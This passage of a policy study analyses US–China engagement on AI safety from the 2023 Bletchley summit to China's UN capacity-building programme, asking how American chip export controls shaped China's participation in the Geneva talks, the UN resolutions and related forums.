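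The declaration described the dangers more specifically than China's Initiative had. The Initiative mentions "unpredictable risks" and says AI must remain under human control, but it doesn't focus on the most advanced models or describe how they might cause a catastrophe. By endorsing the declaration, China accepted an American and British way of describing the problem, about two weeks after Washington had further restricted China's access to the chips that such models require.

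Under the agreed agenda, the countries would identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own policies based on those risks, working with others "as appropriate" and recognising that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. The countries supported an international network of research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

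The Bletchley Declaration is not legally binding. It does not require China to test a model, report an accident, admit an inspector or stop any project. The countries only "encourage" AI developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities, and the developers decide how much to disclose. The declaration sets no deadline for national policies and no procedure for dealing with a country that adopts none. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* argued that what the text left out would matter more over the next year than anything in it.

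The declaration's omissions made it easy for the United States and China to accept. It does not mention chips or export controls, so the United States conceded nothing on them and China did not have to endorse them. It also leaves out China's demands for open-source release and a UN governing body. But it includes wording on the digital divide and on capacity building (help for developing countries to acquire and use AI), which suited Beijing. An article in China Daily (2023) called the Initiative similar in spirit to the declaration. That description fits the Initiative's general language on safety and inclusion much better than its passages on sovereignty.

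### The sessions on the second day

Sunak reserved the second day for a smaller group. The National (2023) describes two sessions. In one, officials from the United States, the EU, the UN and several allied countries were to discuss priorities for the next five years. In the other, governments met the leading AI companies.

The session with the companies produced the summit's most practical agreement. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU agreed that governments have a role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They planned to share results where it was safe and to work towards common standards. Ten AI developers took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company took part.

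Accounts differ on whether China was present that day. The Daily Herald carried a report that it was not. China's ministry of science and technology then said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported on 3 November. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also reports that he was in closed-door meetings. If the ministry was right, Wu took part in private but stayed out of the official handshakes and the group photograph. The British government declined to comment on individual countries, and the ministry referred questions about the arrangements back to London.

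It is also unclear whether China refused to join the testing agreement or never had the chance. The ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to it. Dowden had said on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of "like-minded" countries. There are other possible explanations, including that Wu was junior to the leaders at the table. Exclusion seems more likely, because the governments in the agreement planned to work with others that had "aligned interests" and to test models for national security risks. It is hard to imagine them sharing such results with a country they were barring from advanced chips on national security grounds.

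Testing was one of the few concrete proposals that China and the Western governments shared, since Wu had called for a testing system the day before. China's absence from the agreement is therefore poor evidence that Beijing was pulling back. It better reflects how far Britain and its allies were willing to include China.

### What China's endorsement is worth as evidence

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States 15 days after Washington issued a chip rule stricter than the first. China could easily have responded to the rule by not sending its vice-minister to the summit, since it had no treaty to break and no existing talks to suspend. Its participation is clear evidence against the idea that tighter controls lead directly to withdrawal from AI safety talks.

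Staying away from Bletchley to protest the US chip rule, however, would have embarrassed Sunak, who had defended the invitation against his own party, far more than President Biden. China's attendance is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a forum run by the United States. Beijing also had a reason to keep relations with Washington calm that month, since both governments were preparing for the meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November.

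A sceptic can reply that China gave up nothing by endorsing the declaration and that attending raised its status. China got a place at the first summit of its kind, recognition as a leading AI power, and a chance to present its own proposals to an audience that included many developing countries. Drexel suggested to Henshall that joining safety discussions might at least give China time to work on its own AI. On this view, China would have come to Bletchley whatever Washington did about chips, and its endorsement does not suggest that it would accept limits on its own developers.

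The sceptic is right that nothing at Bletchley tested whether China would accept limits. The testing agreement might have done so, but it was probably closed to China. But a desire for status does not support the withdrawal theory. If Beijing values a seat in these forums for standing and influence, it has a reason to keep the seat when Washington tightens the controls, and perhaps a stronger one, because leaving would let the countries restricting it set the rules. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* called the West's mixed treatment of China hypocritical, but it complained that this would hinder cooperation and did not argue that China should have stayed away.

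Some evidence also suggests real concern. On 26 October several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined foreign colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel noted that the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and wondered whether the scholars had cleared the paper with officials first. That is a guess, and the scholars were not speaking for the government.

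Observers at the time disagreed about whether the two issues could stay separate for long. Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons without having good relations. Drexel was less hopeful, because American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with Washington ahead of shared problems such as climate change. Analysts interviewed by Sim for the South China Morning Post saw the signing as an indication that the two countries could work together on regulating AI while competing elsewhere.

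Drexel also suggested that the controls could make China more cooperative. If its leaders decided that the chip limits would prevent them from keeping up with American AI, they might push for strict international rules to slow the Americans down. They had apparently not reached this conclusion when China issued the Initiative. It sets no limit on the power of AI systems or on the computing used to train them, and in it China asks other countries to share their technology.

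## From the Biden–Xi agreement to the Geneva talks, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit and 29 days after the second round of chip rules. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which took place once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. This was the first official channel on AI between the two governments, and Beijing could suspend it in protest.

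### Two accounts of the Woodside agreement

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists talks on AI among several areas for dialogue and cooperation, next to a working group on illegal drugs, but does not mention risk or safety in connection with the AI talks. Neither side gave a date, an agenda or the names of the officials who would attend.

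In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) called the agreement modest. Sheehan, who wrote the part on AI, warned that Chinese ministries were pushing different approaches and that the leadership had sent mixed messages about which ministry would represent China abroad. The internet regulator had led the drafting of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, but the science ministry had attended the Bletchley summit. Sheehan also thought the two countries should compare their domestic rules and safety practices before trying for a binding agreement, because domestic rules were what constrained developers.

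Xi raised the chip controls at the same meeting. According to the foreign ministry, he told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and asked him to lift the sanctions. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that he made the AI talks conditional on that request. Biden replied that he would keep advanced US technology from being used against American security "without unduly limiting trade and investment", wording his officials were still using nine months later.

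The presidents also restored several of the military contacts that China had broken off in 2022. Kardon, who wrote the part on defence, noted that Beijing tends to present resuming such contacts as a concession that it can trade for something else. Beijing could now do the same with the AI talks.

### Preparations in early 2024

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions next steps towards a dialogue on AI in the spring. Xinhua's *Top Chinese diplomat meets US national security advisor* (2024) is more definite, reporting an agreement to hold the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue mechanism, which implies that more would follow.

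Wang told Sullivan that no country should use national security as a pretext to contain another's development. Xinhua adds that both sides agreed to further discuss the boundary between national security and ordinary economic activity. The White House readout does not mention this agreement, although China had been asking for this discussion about chips. Chinese officials may have seen the AI talks as one place to have it, which would help explain their conduct in Geneva.

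Xi went further when Biden telephoned him on 2 April. According to the Chinese readout, reprinted by the newsletter Pekingnology as *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Joe Biden on the Phone*, Xi warned that China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington insisted on containing its high-tech development. The readout still lists AI among the subjects for dialogue. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that the two leaders encouraged progress on the talks. On 26 April the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced in Beijing that the talks would begin within weeks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’*.

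### American measures from March to May

Washington took a series of smaller steps on chips during these months, none on the scale of the October 2022 or October 2023 rules. On 29 March the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released corrections to the October 2023 rules, effective 4 April, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Computing Items*. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) highlights that a seller who must notify BIS before exporting a certain chip must also do so before exporting a computer that contains it, and that parts that will end up in Chinese-made chipmaking tools need a licence for the initial export.

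Asia Times treated the corrections as a further tightening and noted that Xi's warning of 2 April came after them. The corrections could have prompted the warning, but they don't match its content very well. Xi complained about a series of measures and the growing number of Chinese names on American sanctions lists, while the corrections mostly explained how existing rules applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 11 more entities, six of them in China, to the Entity List, effective 11 April 2024 (*Commerce Adds 11 Entities to the Entity List*, 2024). According to a Reuters report carried by FBC News, a Commerce official accused four of the Chinese entities of providing AI chips to China's military modernisation programmes: Linkzol (Beijing) Technology, Xi'an Like Innovative Information Technology, Beijing Anwise Technology and Sitonholy (Tianjin).

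On 7 May, a week before Geneva, the Commerce Department confirmed that it had revoked some licences for sales to Huawei. Alper, Potkin and Shepardson (2024) reported in *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei* that Intel and Qualcomm were among the companies affected. The licences covered chips for laptops and phones, not the chips developers use to train large models. Republicans in Congress had been pressing for tougher action, and Huawei's launch of a laptop with a new Intel processor in April had angered them further. China's foreign ministry repeated its complaint that the United States was abusing export controls.

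Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Commerce Adds 37 PRC Entities to Entity List* (2024). BIS listed 22 of the organisations over quantum technology, 11 over China's high-altitude balloons and four over military drones. The formal notice, the Federal Register's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), is dated 14 May, the day of the Geneva talks.

Biden also announced higher tariffs on $18 billion of Chinese goods that day. According to the White House's *President Biden Takes Action to Protect American Workers and Businesses* (2024), the rate on semiconductors would rise from 25% to 50% by 2025, and the rate on electric vehicles from 25% to 100% in 2024. Unlike export controls, which limit the chips China can buy, tariffs make Chinese chips more expensive for American buyers. The announcement still angered Beijing, and China's commerce ministry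 warned that the tariffs would "severely affect the atmosphere for bilateral cooperation", according to IndustryWeek's *US to Raise Tariffs on $18 Billion of China Imports Including Chips*. Reporters had asked the US Treasury secretary about possible tariffs the day before, so the delegates in Geneva very likely knew they were coming.

China did not cancel or postpone the talks despite having several occasions to do so, which is some evidence that it wanted the channel. But only the corrections and the April listings had much to do with AI chips, and the listings affected a handful of buyers. China's participation in Geneva therefore shows that it would tolerate steady friction, but not how it would have responded if Washington had issued a major new chip rule the week before.

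### What the Americans said in advance

American officials tried to lower expectations before the meeting. They told reporters they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI and were not seeking a joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). They ruled out technical collaboration or joint research, and one added that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". When asked whether the two countries might agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, an official expected the talks to cover the full range of risks but would not be more specific.

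Before the delegations met, Washington had excluded China's main grievance from negotiation, but it planned to raise its own complaints. *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters story carried by CNBC Africa, reports that a US official accused China of deploying AI in ways that often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and saw the talks as a chance to tell Beijing so directly.

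### Who went to Geneva

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) named Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center as heads of the US delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technologies. Commerce Department officials joined them, but the statement does not mention whether any worked for BIS.

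Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. Five other bodies sent officials:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

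The two governments published matching lists. Neither list includes a defence ministry.

### The two readouts

The White House released the American readout. Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on social media, and Geopolitechs translated it in full. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) is a shorter English version on the Chinese government's website.

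| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other concerns of each side |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Economic benefits | AI should help sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Both sides described how they use AI for economic and social development |
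| Aim for AI systems | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Keep building a global consensus | The UN as the main channel, leading to a global framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

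The two sides were close on general principles but differed most on who should make international rules. The United States mentioned a global consensus but no institution, while China wanted the UN to lead. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) pointed out that UN leadership could sideline Washington. Neither government described a particular danger, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or gave a date for another meeting.

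The United States published its accusation that China had misused AI, and China published its objection to the restrictions, but neither government's text mentioned the other's complaint. China's objection is stronger in CGTN's translation, which has "restrictions and repression", than in Geopolitechs's, which has "restrictions and pressure".

The White House also described the Woodside agreement slightly differently after Geneva. Its 2023 readout mentioned only "government talks", but in May 2024 it wrote that the presidents had affirmed the need to convene government "experts". The change may just be loose drafting, or it may reflect a view among US officials that the Chinese delegation in Geneva had too few experts.

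### Why the delegations were mismatched

Later American accounts suggest that the US side was indeed unhappy with China's choice of delegates. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (Geopolitechs, May 2026) cites people familiar with the discussions, who said that many on the US side were not particularly satisfied. Some complained privately that the Chinese team had too many diplomats and general policy officials and did not engage seriously with the risks of frontier models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also call the meeting a mismatch in their Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In their view, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

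These accounts are second-hand and date from two years after the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither readout supports. Their description of the Chinese team is not quite fair either, since the team included the internet regulator and the science ministry, both of which work on AI directly. The names and qualifications of the people they sent are not public, so it is hard to tell how much expertise those people had.

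Beijing's choice of team leader is clearer evidence. It picked Yang, a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, rather than someone from the foreign ministry's arms control department. Soon after the meeting, Geopolitechs took this as a sign that China cared mainly about the wider relationship, while the Americans had come for a professional exchange on risk. If that is right, Yang was doing roughly what his job required when he raised the two countries' largest dispute over AI.

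The two sides also disagreed about what was urgent. Geopolitechs reported that, in discussions among scholars in the months before Geneva, Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as the use of advanced models to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and whether it would control these risks as strictly as the United States would. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI and how far American export controls would go.

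American officials had come to explain the dangers of advanced AI, but some of the Chinese experts thought China was already ahead in regulation and doubted that Washington could regulate its own companies. Chinese companies had to label AI-generated content, use lawful training data and pass safety assessments, while the United States had no AI law from Congress and relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that might not survive the election.

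Chinese accounts of the meeting were friendlier than the American complaints. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for hindering cooperation, but presented China as open to more talks. Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" that produced no concrete results, but considered it a success that the two governments had discussed AI calmly at a tense time, and expected a second round. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, also saw value in the precedent, but expected export controls to remain a source of friction. It suggested that the next round focus on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

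The Americans seem to have been disappointed because they judged the meeting by its technical content, and by that measure it probably did fail. But they had also ruled out discussing the subject that mattered most to China, and their own complaint about Chinese misuse of AI was hardly technical either. Geopolitechs guessed that the complaint referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that the coming US election made it useful to raise.

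### The Seoul summit a week later

South Korea and Britain held the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders from a small group of mostly Western and allied countries met online. China was not in the group and did not join its declaration. A Chinese delegation attended the ministers' session on the second day, but China did not endorse the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the European Union did. The statement dealt with severe risks from frontier models, including help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 developers that signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments.

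This was less than China had done at Bletchley, where it endorsed the main text. The chip measures of that spring are a possible but unconvincing reason, since China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration 15 days after the US issued a much tougher rule. China may have disliked the more specific wording, or seen less point in endorsing a document from a process whose core group excluded it. It was also about to put its own resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly.

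### The second round that never took place

AI safety came up again when Sullivan went to Beijing in late August 2024. In a press call before the trip, a senior administration official included it among the areas where Washington wanted to make progress (White House, *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official*, 2024). The official also said that the next administration would decide how to use the channels it inherited.

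Sullivan and Wang met on 27 and 28 August. According to the Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue in due course. Sullivan was more cautious, speaking only of "work towards another round" in the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). The two sides were planning more AI talks despite their dispute over chips. In the same remarks, Sullivan described a "vigorous give-and-take" over technology restrictions, in which he defended them as targeted and the Chinese repeated their public position.

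The video call between regional military commanders promised in the same Chinese press release took place in September. The AI round had still not taken place when Biden left office on 20 January 2025, and neither government has published an account of who proposed dates or who turned them down.

Washington may have lost interest in the talks. Its officials were reportedly unhappy with the Geneva meeting, and Sullivan's wording in August was the less committed of the two. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. That is limited evidence of lost interest, because China had no such institute at the time, and a government can exclude a rival from a group of allies while still wanting to talk to it separately. The US election alone may explain the lack of a second meeting, since a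 delegation that met in November or December would have been talking to officials with a few weeks left in their jobs.

Beijing may also have stalled, perhaps because it preferred to wait for the next president or saw little use in another meeting at which the Americans would refuse to discuss chips. Another large round of chip rules, which BIS issued on 2 December, would have given China a reason to hold back, but it came more than three months after the August agreement and so cannot explain why no meeting took place in the autumn.

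When China breaks off talks to make a point, it also tends to say so publicly. In July 2024 it announced that it was suspending arms control talks with the United States, citing American weapons sales to Taiwan. It made no such announcement about the AI talks, and a month later it agreed to a second round. In November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. Beijing was evidently still willing to deal with Washington on AI.

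The evidence on Biden's last months is too thin to assign blame, but the evidence for 2025 is somewhat better. A week after Geneva, RSIS had warned that Donald Trump might suspend the talks if he won. According to Geopolitechs, some people hoped that his White House would revive them, but the administration remained fairly cold towards the idea, and its discussions with China about AI mostly concerned export controls and computing power. This is one newsletter's judgement, though its author had taken part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, which continued. The governments did not return to the subject until the spring of 2026, when a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing.

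## The UN resolutions of 2024 and China's capacity-building programme

In the first half of 2024, around the time of the Geneva talks, the United States and China each took a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The Assembly adopted the American resolution on 21 March and the Chinese one on 1 July, and each country co-sponsored the other's. China then based an action plan, a group of supporting countries and a series of workshops for officials from developing countries on its resolution.

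### What a resolution can do

General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding (Axios, *Scoop*, 2024), though the Security Council can pass ones that are. The Assembly "encourages" and "calls upon" governments, and those that ignore it face no penalty. It has more power over the UN itself. It can ask the Secretary-General for a report, as it did in the Chinese resolution, or set up a new body, as it did in 2025 with a scientific panel on AI. Diplomats also reuse wording from old resolutions, because a government that has accepted a phrase once finds it awkward to object to it later.

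A country co-sponsors a resolution by adding its name to the draft before the Assembly acts on it. This publicly shows more support than staying silent, but gives the country no extra duty to carry out the resolution. The Assembly adopted both AI resolutions without a vote, so no government objected to either text strongly enough to insist on a vote.

### The two texts compared

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking China's support for the resolution since December 2023, according to Axios. The United States accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. Developing countries, for example, wanted the text to recognise that AI threatens jobs and that fair access to it depends on electricity and broadband. The draft of 11 March, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), lists 55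 sponsors, not including China. China joined them at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

In May, China's mission to the UN announced that it was preparing a resolution to complement other countries' initiatives (The Business Standard, *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*). Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists the first 28 sponsors, none of them Western. Some, such as Iran, Syria and Cuba, were under heavy American sanctions, but four, including Zambia, had also been early sponsors of the American draft. By the day of adoption, the resolution had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States.

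| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Capacity building in developing countries |
| Early sponsors | 55, without China | 28, without the United States |
| Sponsors at adoption | 123, with China | More than 140, with the United States |
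| Safety measures | Testing, incident reporting, risk monitoring, safeguards | General references to risk |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The American resolution contains far more on safety than China's. One paragraph lists 17 things for governments to promote, including testing AI systems before deployment, letting users and outsiders report misuse and incidents, and monitoring risks throughout a system's life. China endorsed all of them by co-sponsoring the resolution. China's own resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), reaffirms the American one and repeats its standard of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but adds no safety measures. It refers to minimising the risks of AI and encourages governments to consider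 both benefits and risks when they expand the use of open-source systems.

Neither resolution deals with the severe risks that both countries had recognised at Bletchley. The American one comes closest, with a reference to accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". China's omission of biological weapons and loss of human control is weak evidence that it was reluctant to address them, since the United States also left them out when it wanted the consent of the whole Assembly.

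### The clause on the business environment

In the sixth paragraph of the Chinese resolution, the Assembly calls on the international community to promote "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment across the life cycle" of AI systems. The resolution never mentions export controls, but a Chinese diplomat can easily apply this clause to them. The resolution defines the life cycle to include development, sale and procurement. When BIS refuses a licence because the buyer is in China, the refusal makes those stages harder for Chinese companies than for their competitors. An American diplomat can reply that the clause covers AI systems, not the chips they run on, and that a limit imposed for national security is not commercial discrimination. The words "on mutually agreed terms" also leave every seller free to refuse a transfer of technology.

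The American resolution had already used almost the same phrase, in a long paragraph about cooperation between governments, companies and civil society, where it looks like an ordinary appeal for open competition. China gave the phrase its own paragraph and addressed it to the international community, which makes it easier to use against governments. The United States could hardly reject language from its own resolution. It is unclear who first suggested the phrase, and the United States may have added it to its draft at another country's request.

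The preamble of the Chinese text also warns that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development and cooperation. China calls unilateral sanctions illegal and the United States considers its controls lawful, so both could accept the line but interpret it differently.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, applied the business clause to American policy on the day the Assembly adopted it. On 21 June the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that China firmly opposed "these sanctions" and did not think such actions fostered an inclusive business environment (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). His remarks support the idea that China wanted the clause partly for its dispute with Washington. However, he was criticising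 the investment proposal rather than the chip rules, and at the same press conference he praised the "positive role" of the United States in the negotiations.

China's resolution of December 2021 was much blunter, complaining of "undue restrictions" on exports, and it passed with 53 countries voting against it. The 2024 resolution has no such phrase, but the evidence doesn't establish that China gave it up to win American support. The draft of 25 June has the same wording as the adopted text, so any bargaining came earlier. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) mentions four rounds of consultations and quotes Fu as saying that China had taken on board "reasonable views and suggestions". A spokesperson for the US mission said the negotiations were meant to ensure that the text furthered the approach of the March resolution. Neither Fu nor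 the spokesperson named a clause that China had dropped.

### The Shanghai Declaration and the action plan

China hosted the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in the same week and issued a declaration there. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) uses the language of an agreement ("we agree", "we resolve") but lists no signatories, so it is better evidence of what China wanted others to accept than of any actual agreement.

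One of the Shanghai declaration's five sections is about safety. Much of the section repeats the recommendations on risk in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, but it also has a passage on sharing methods for testing and certifying AI with international organisations. The declaration's complaints are milder than the Initiative's objections to monopolies and coercive measures. Its only requests are that countries "avoid technical barriers" and ensure equal rights in developing AI "without any form of discrimination".

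On 25 September 2024, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a meeting on capacity building that China and Zambia held at UN headquarters. The full text, included in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, has five goals and ten Chinese actions. Four of the goals concern infrastructure, industry, training and data. The fifth, on safety, went further than anything in the July resolution. Under it, China supports common frameworks for assessing AI risks under the UN and proposes that countries jointly assess the risks of AI research and applications.

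China's matching action is weaker. China says it is "ready" to share its policies and technical practices in testing and regulation, but it gives no date, budget or partner. The plan's only promise that outsiders could easily check was to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025.

Wang's speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024), was more pointed than anything in his ministry's plan, which China wanted other governments to support. He told countries not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate" and said that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony".

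### The Group of Friends

Wang also proposed a Group of Friends, the UN's term for an informal circle of countries that support a cause. It first met on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington issued its next large round of chip rules. Representatives of more than 80 countries attended, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. In the newspaper's account, Fu made China's usual call for an open and non-discriminatory environment and insisted that AI "must always be under human control", but did not mention chips.

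Lingua Sinica, a site that follows Chinese-language media, cautions that "friendship" in the Communist Party's diplomacy generally implies that partners will accommodate China's core interests. Beijing may see the Group that way, but the Group's activities show little sign of it. In May 2026, Fu Cong said the Group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, but he did not mention any joint position on technology restrictions (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

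### The workshops China held

China held the first workshop in Shanghai in early September 2024, before it announced the plan. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the opening, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), and Wang said nearly 40 countries were represented. The second ran from 12 to 17 May 2025 at Tsinghua University in Beijing, with 37 representatives from 35 developing countries (Zhao, 2025, *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building*). Officials from more than 20 countries attended the third, which opened in Shanghai on 20 October, according to the ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025).

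That makes three workshops in the ministry's numbered series, one of them held before China promised ten. But the promise also covered seminars, and other organisations ran their own courses. *AI for all* (Bi, 2025) describes one on 23 October at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, linked to the UN's industrial development agency and attended by officials from Indonesia, Egypt, Brazil and elsewhere. China may have reached ten if seminars and other organisations' courses are counted, but Fu did not claim this in 2026.

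Fu Cong's attendance figures are hard to reconcile. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025), delivered six days before the second numbered workshop opened, he claimed two seminars with more than 180 participants. A year later he gave a figure of nearly 200 for three workshops. He was presumably counting different events. The programme was small by either figure. Xi's July 2026 promise of 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, reported in Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026), would expand it several times over.

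The workshops also promote Chinese technology. In *Developing AI for Good and for All to Answer the Call* (Ma, 2025), Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told participants in Beijing that they would visit leading AI companies, and he praised DeepSeek, a cheap and open Chinese model. He also warned that "digital dividends should not become digital hegemony". Officials who learn about AI this way may well become more inclined to use Chinese systems, whatever they think of American export controls.

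### Safety policy or a coalition against restrictions

The July resolution, the Shanghai Declaration and the action plan deal mostly with subjects such as infrastructure, training and data. Safety has no paragraph of its own among the resolution's 15, and it accounts for one of five sections in the declaration and one of five goals in the action plan. The passages that China could use against export controls are shorter still. The texts therefore give some support to both China's defenders and its critics, but most of their content supports neither. Defenders can describe all this as safety engagement by a country that puts development first, while critics can describe it as an attempt to gather developing countries against American technology restrictions, with safety mentioned mainly for appearances.

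The argument that China was building a coalition against the chip controls rests mainly on what Chinese officials said in speeches and press conferences. The resolution needed other governments' acceptance, and its wording of the complaint is so vague that the United States co-sponsored it. None of the documents includes a call to oppose or evade export controls, and a group formed for that purpose would have been unlikely to welcome American diplomats to its first meeting. A looser version of the argument is more convincing. China presents itself as the country that shares AI while richer ones keep it for themselves, and the goodwill this earns could help it in the chip dispute even if it never mentions chips.

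Many other governments also stress development, and China was offering them what they had been asking for. Before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

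The chip rules do not explain the programme's timing well either. China had been taking AI proposals to the UN since 2021, and it announced its resolution two months after the American one passed. It became more active at the UN in the year after the Geneva talks, when the two governments held no second round, but its UN work had begun before those talks stalled.

China co-sponsored the March resolution, which had substantive safety content. The July resolution was China's own proposal, but only a small part of it concerned safety. The joint risk assessments in the action plan would have brought China's programme closer to the work that Western governments had agreed on at Bletchley without China. Fu's 2026 list of the Group's achievements does not include any such assessments.

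## November and December 2024: the nuclear launch statement and the memory chip rule

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later, BIS issued its third major round of chip rules, which restricted China's access to the fast memory that AI chips need. After each of the earlier rounds, China had to decide whether to take part in an upcoming summit, first in The Hague and then at Bletchley. This time the rule came after China had made its statement, so it tested whether China would stand by what it had said.

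### Arms control and military AI before Lima

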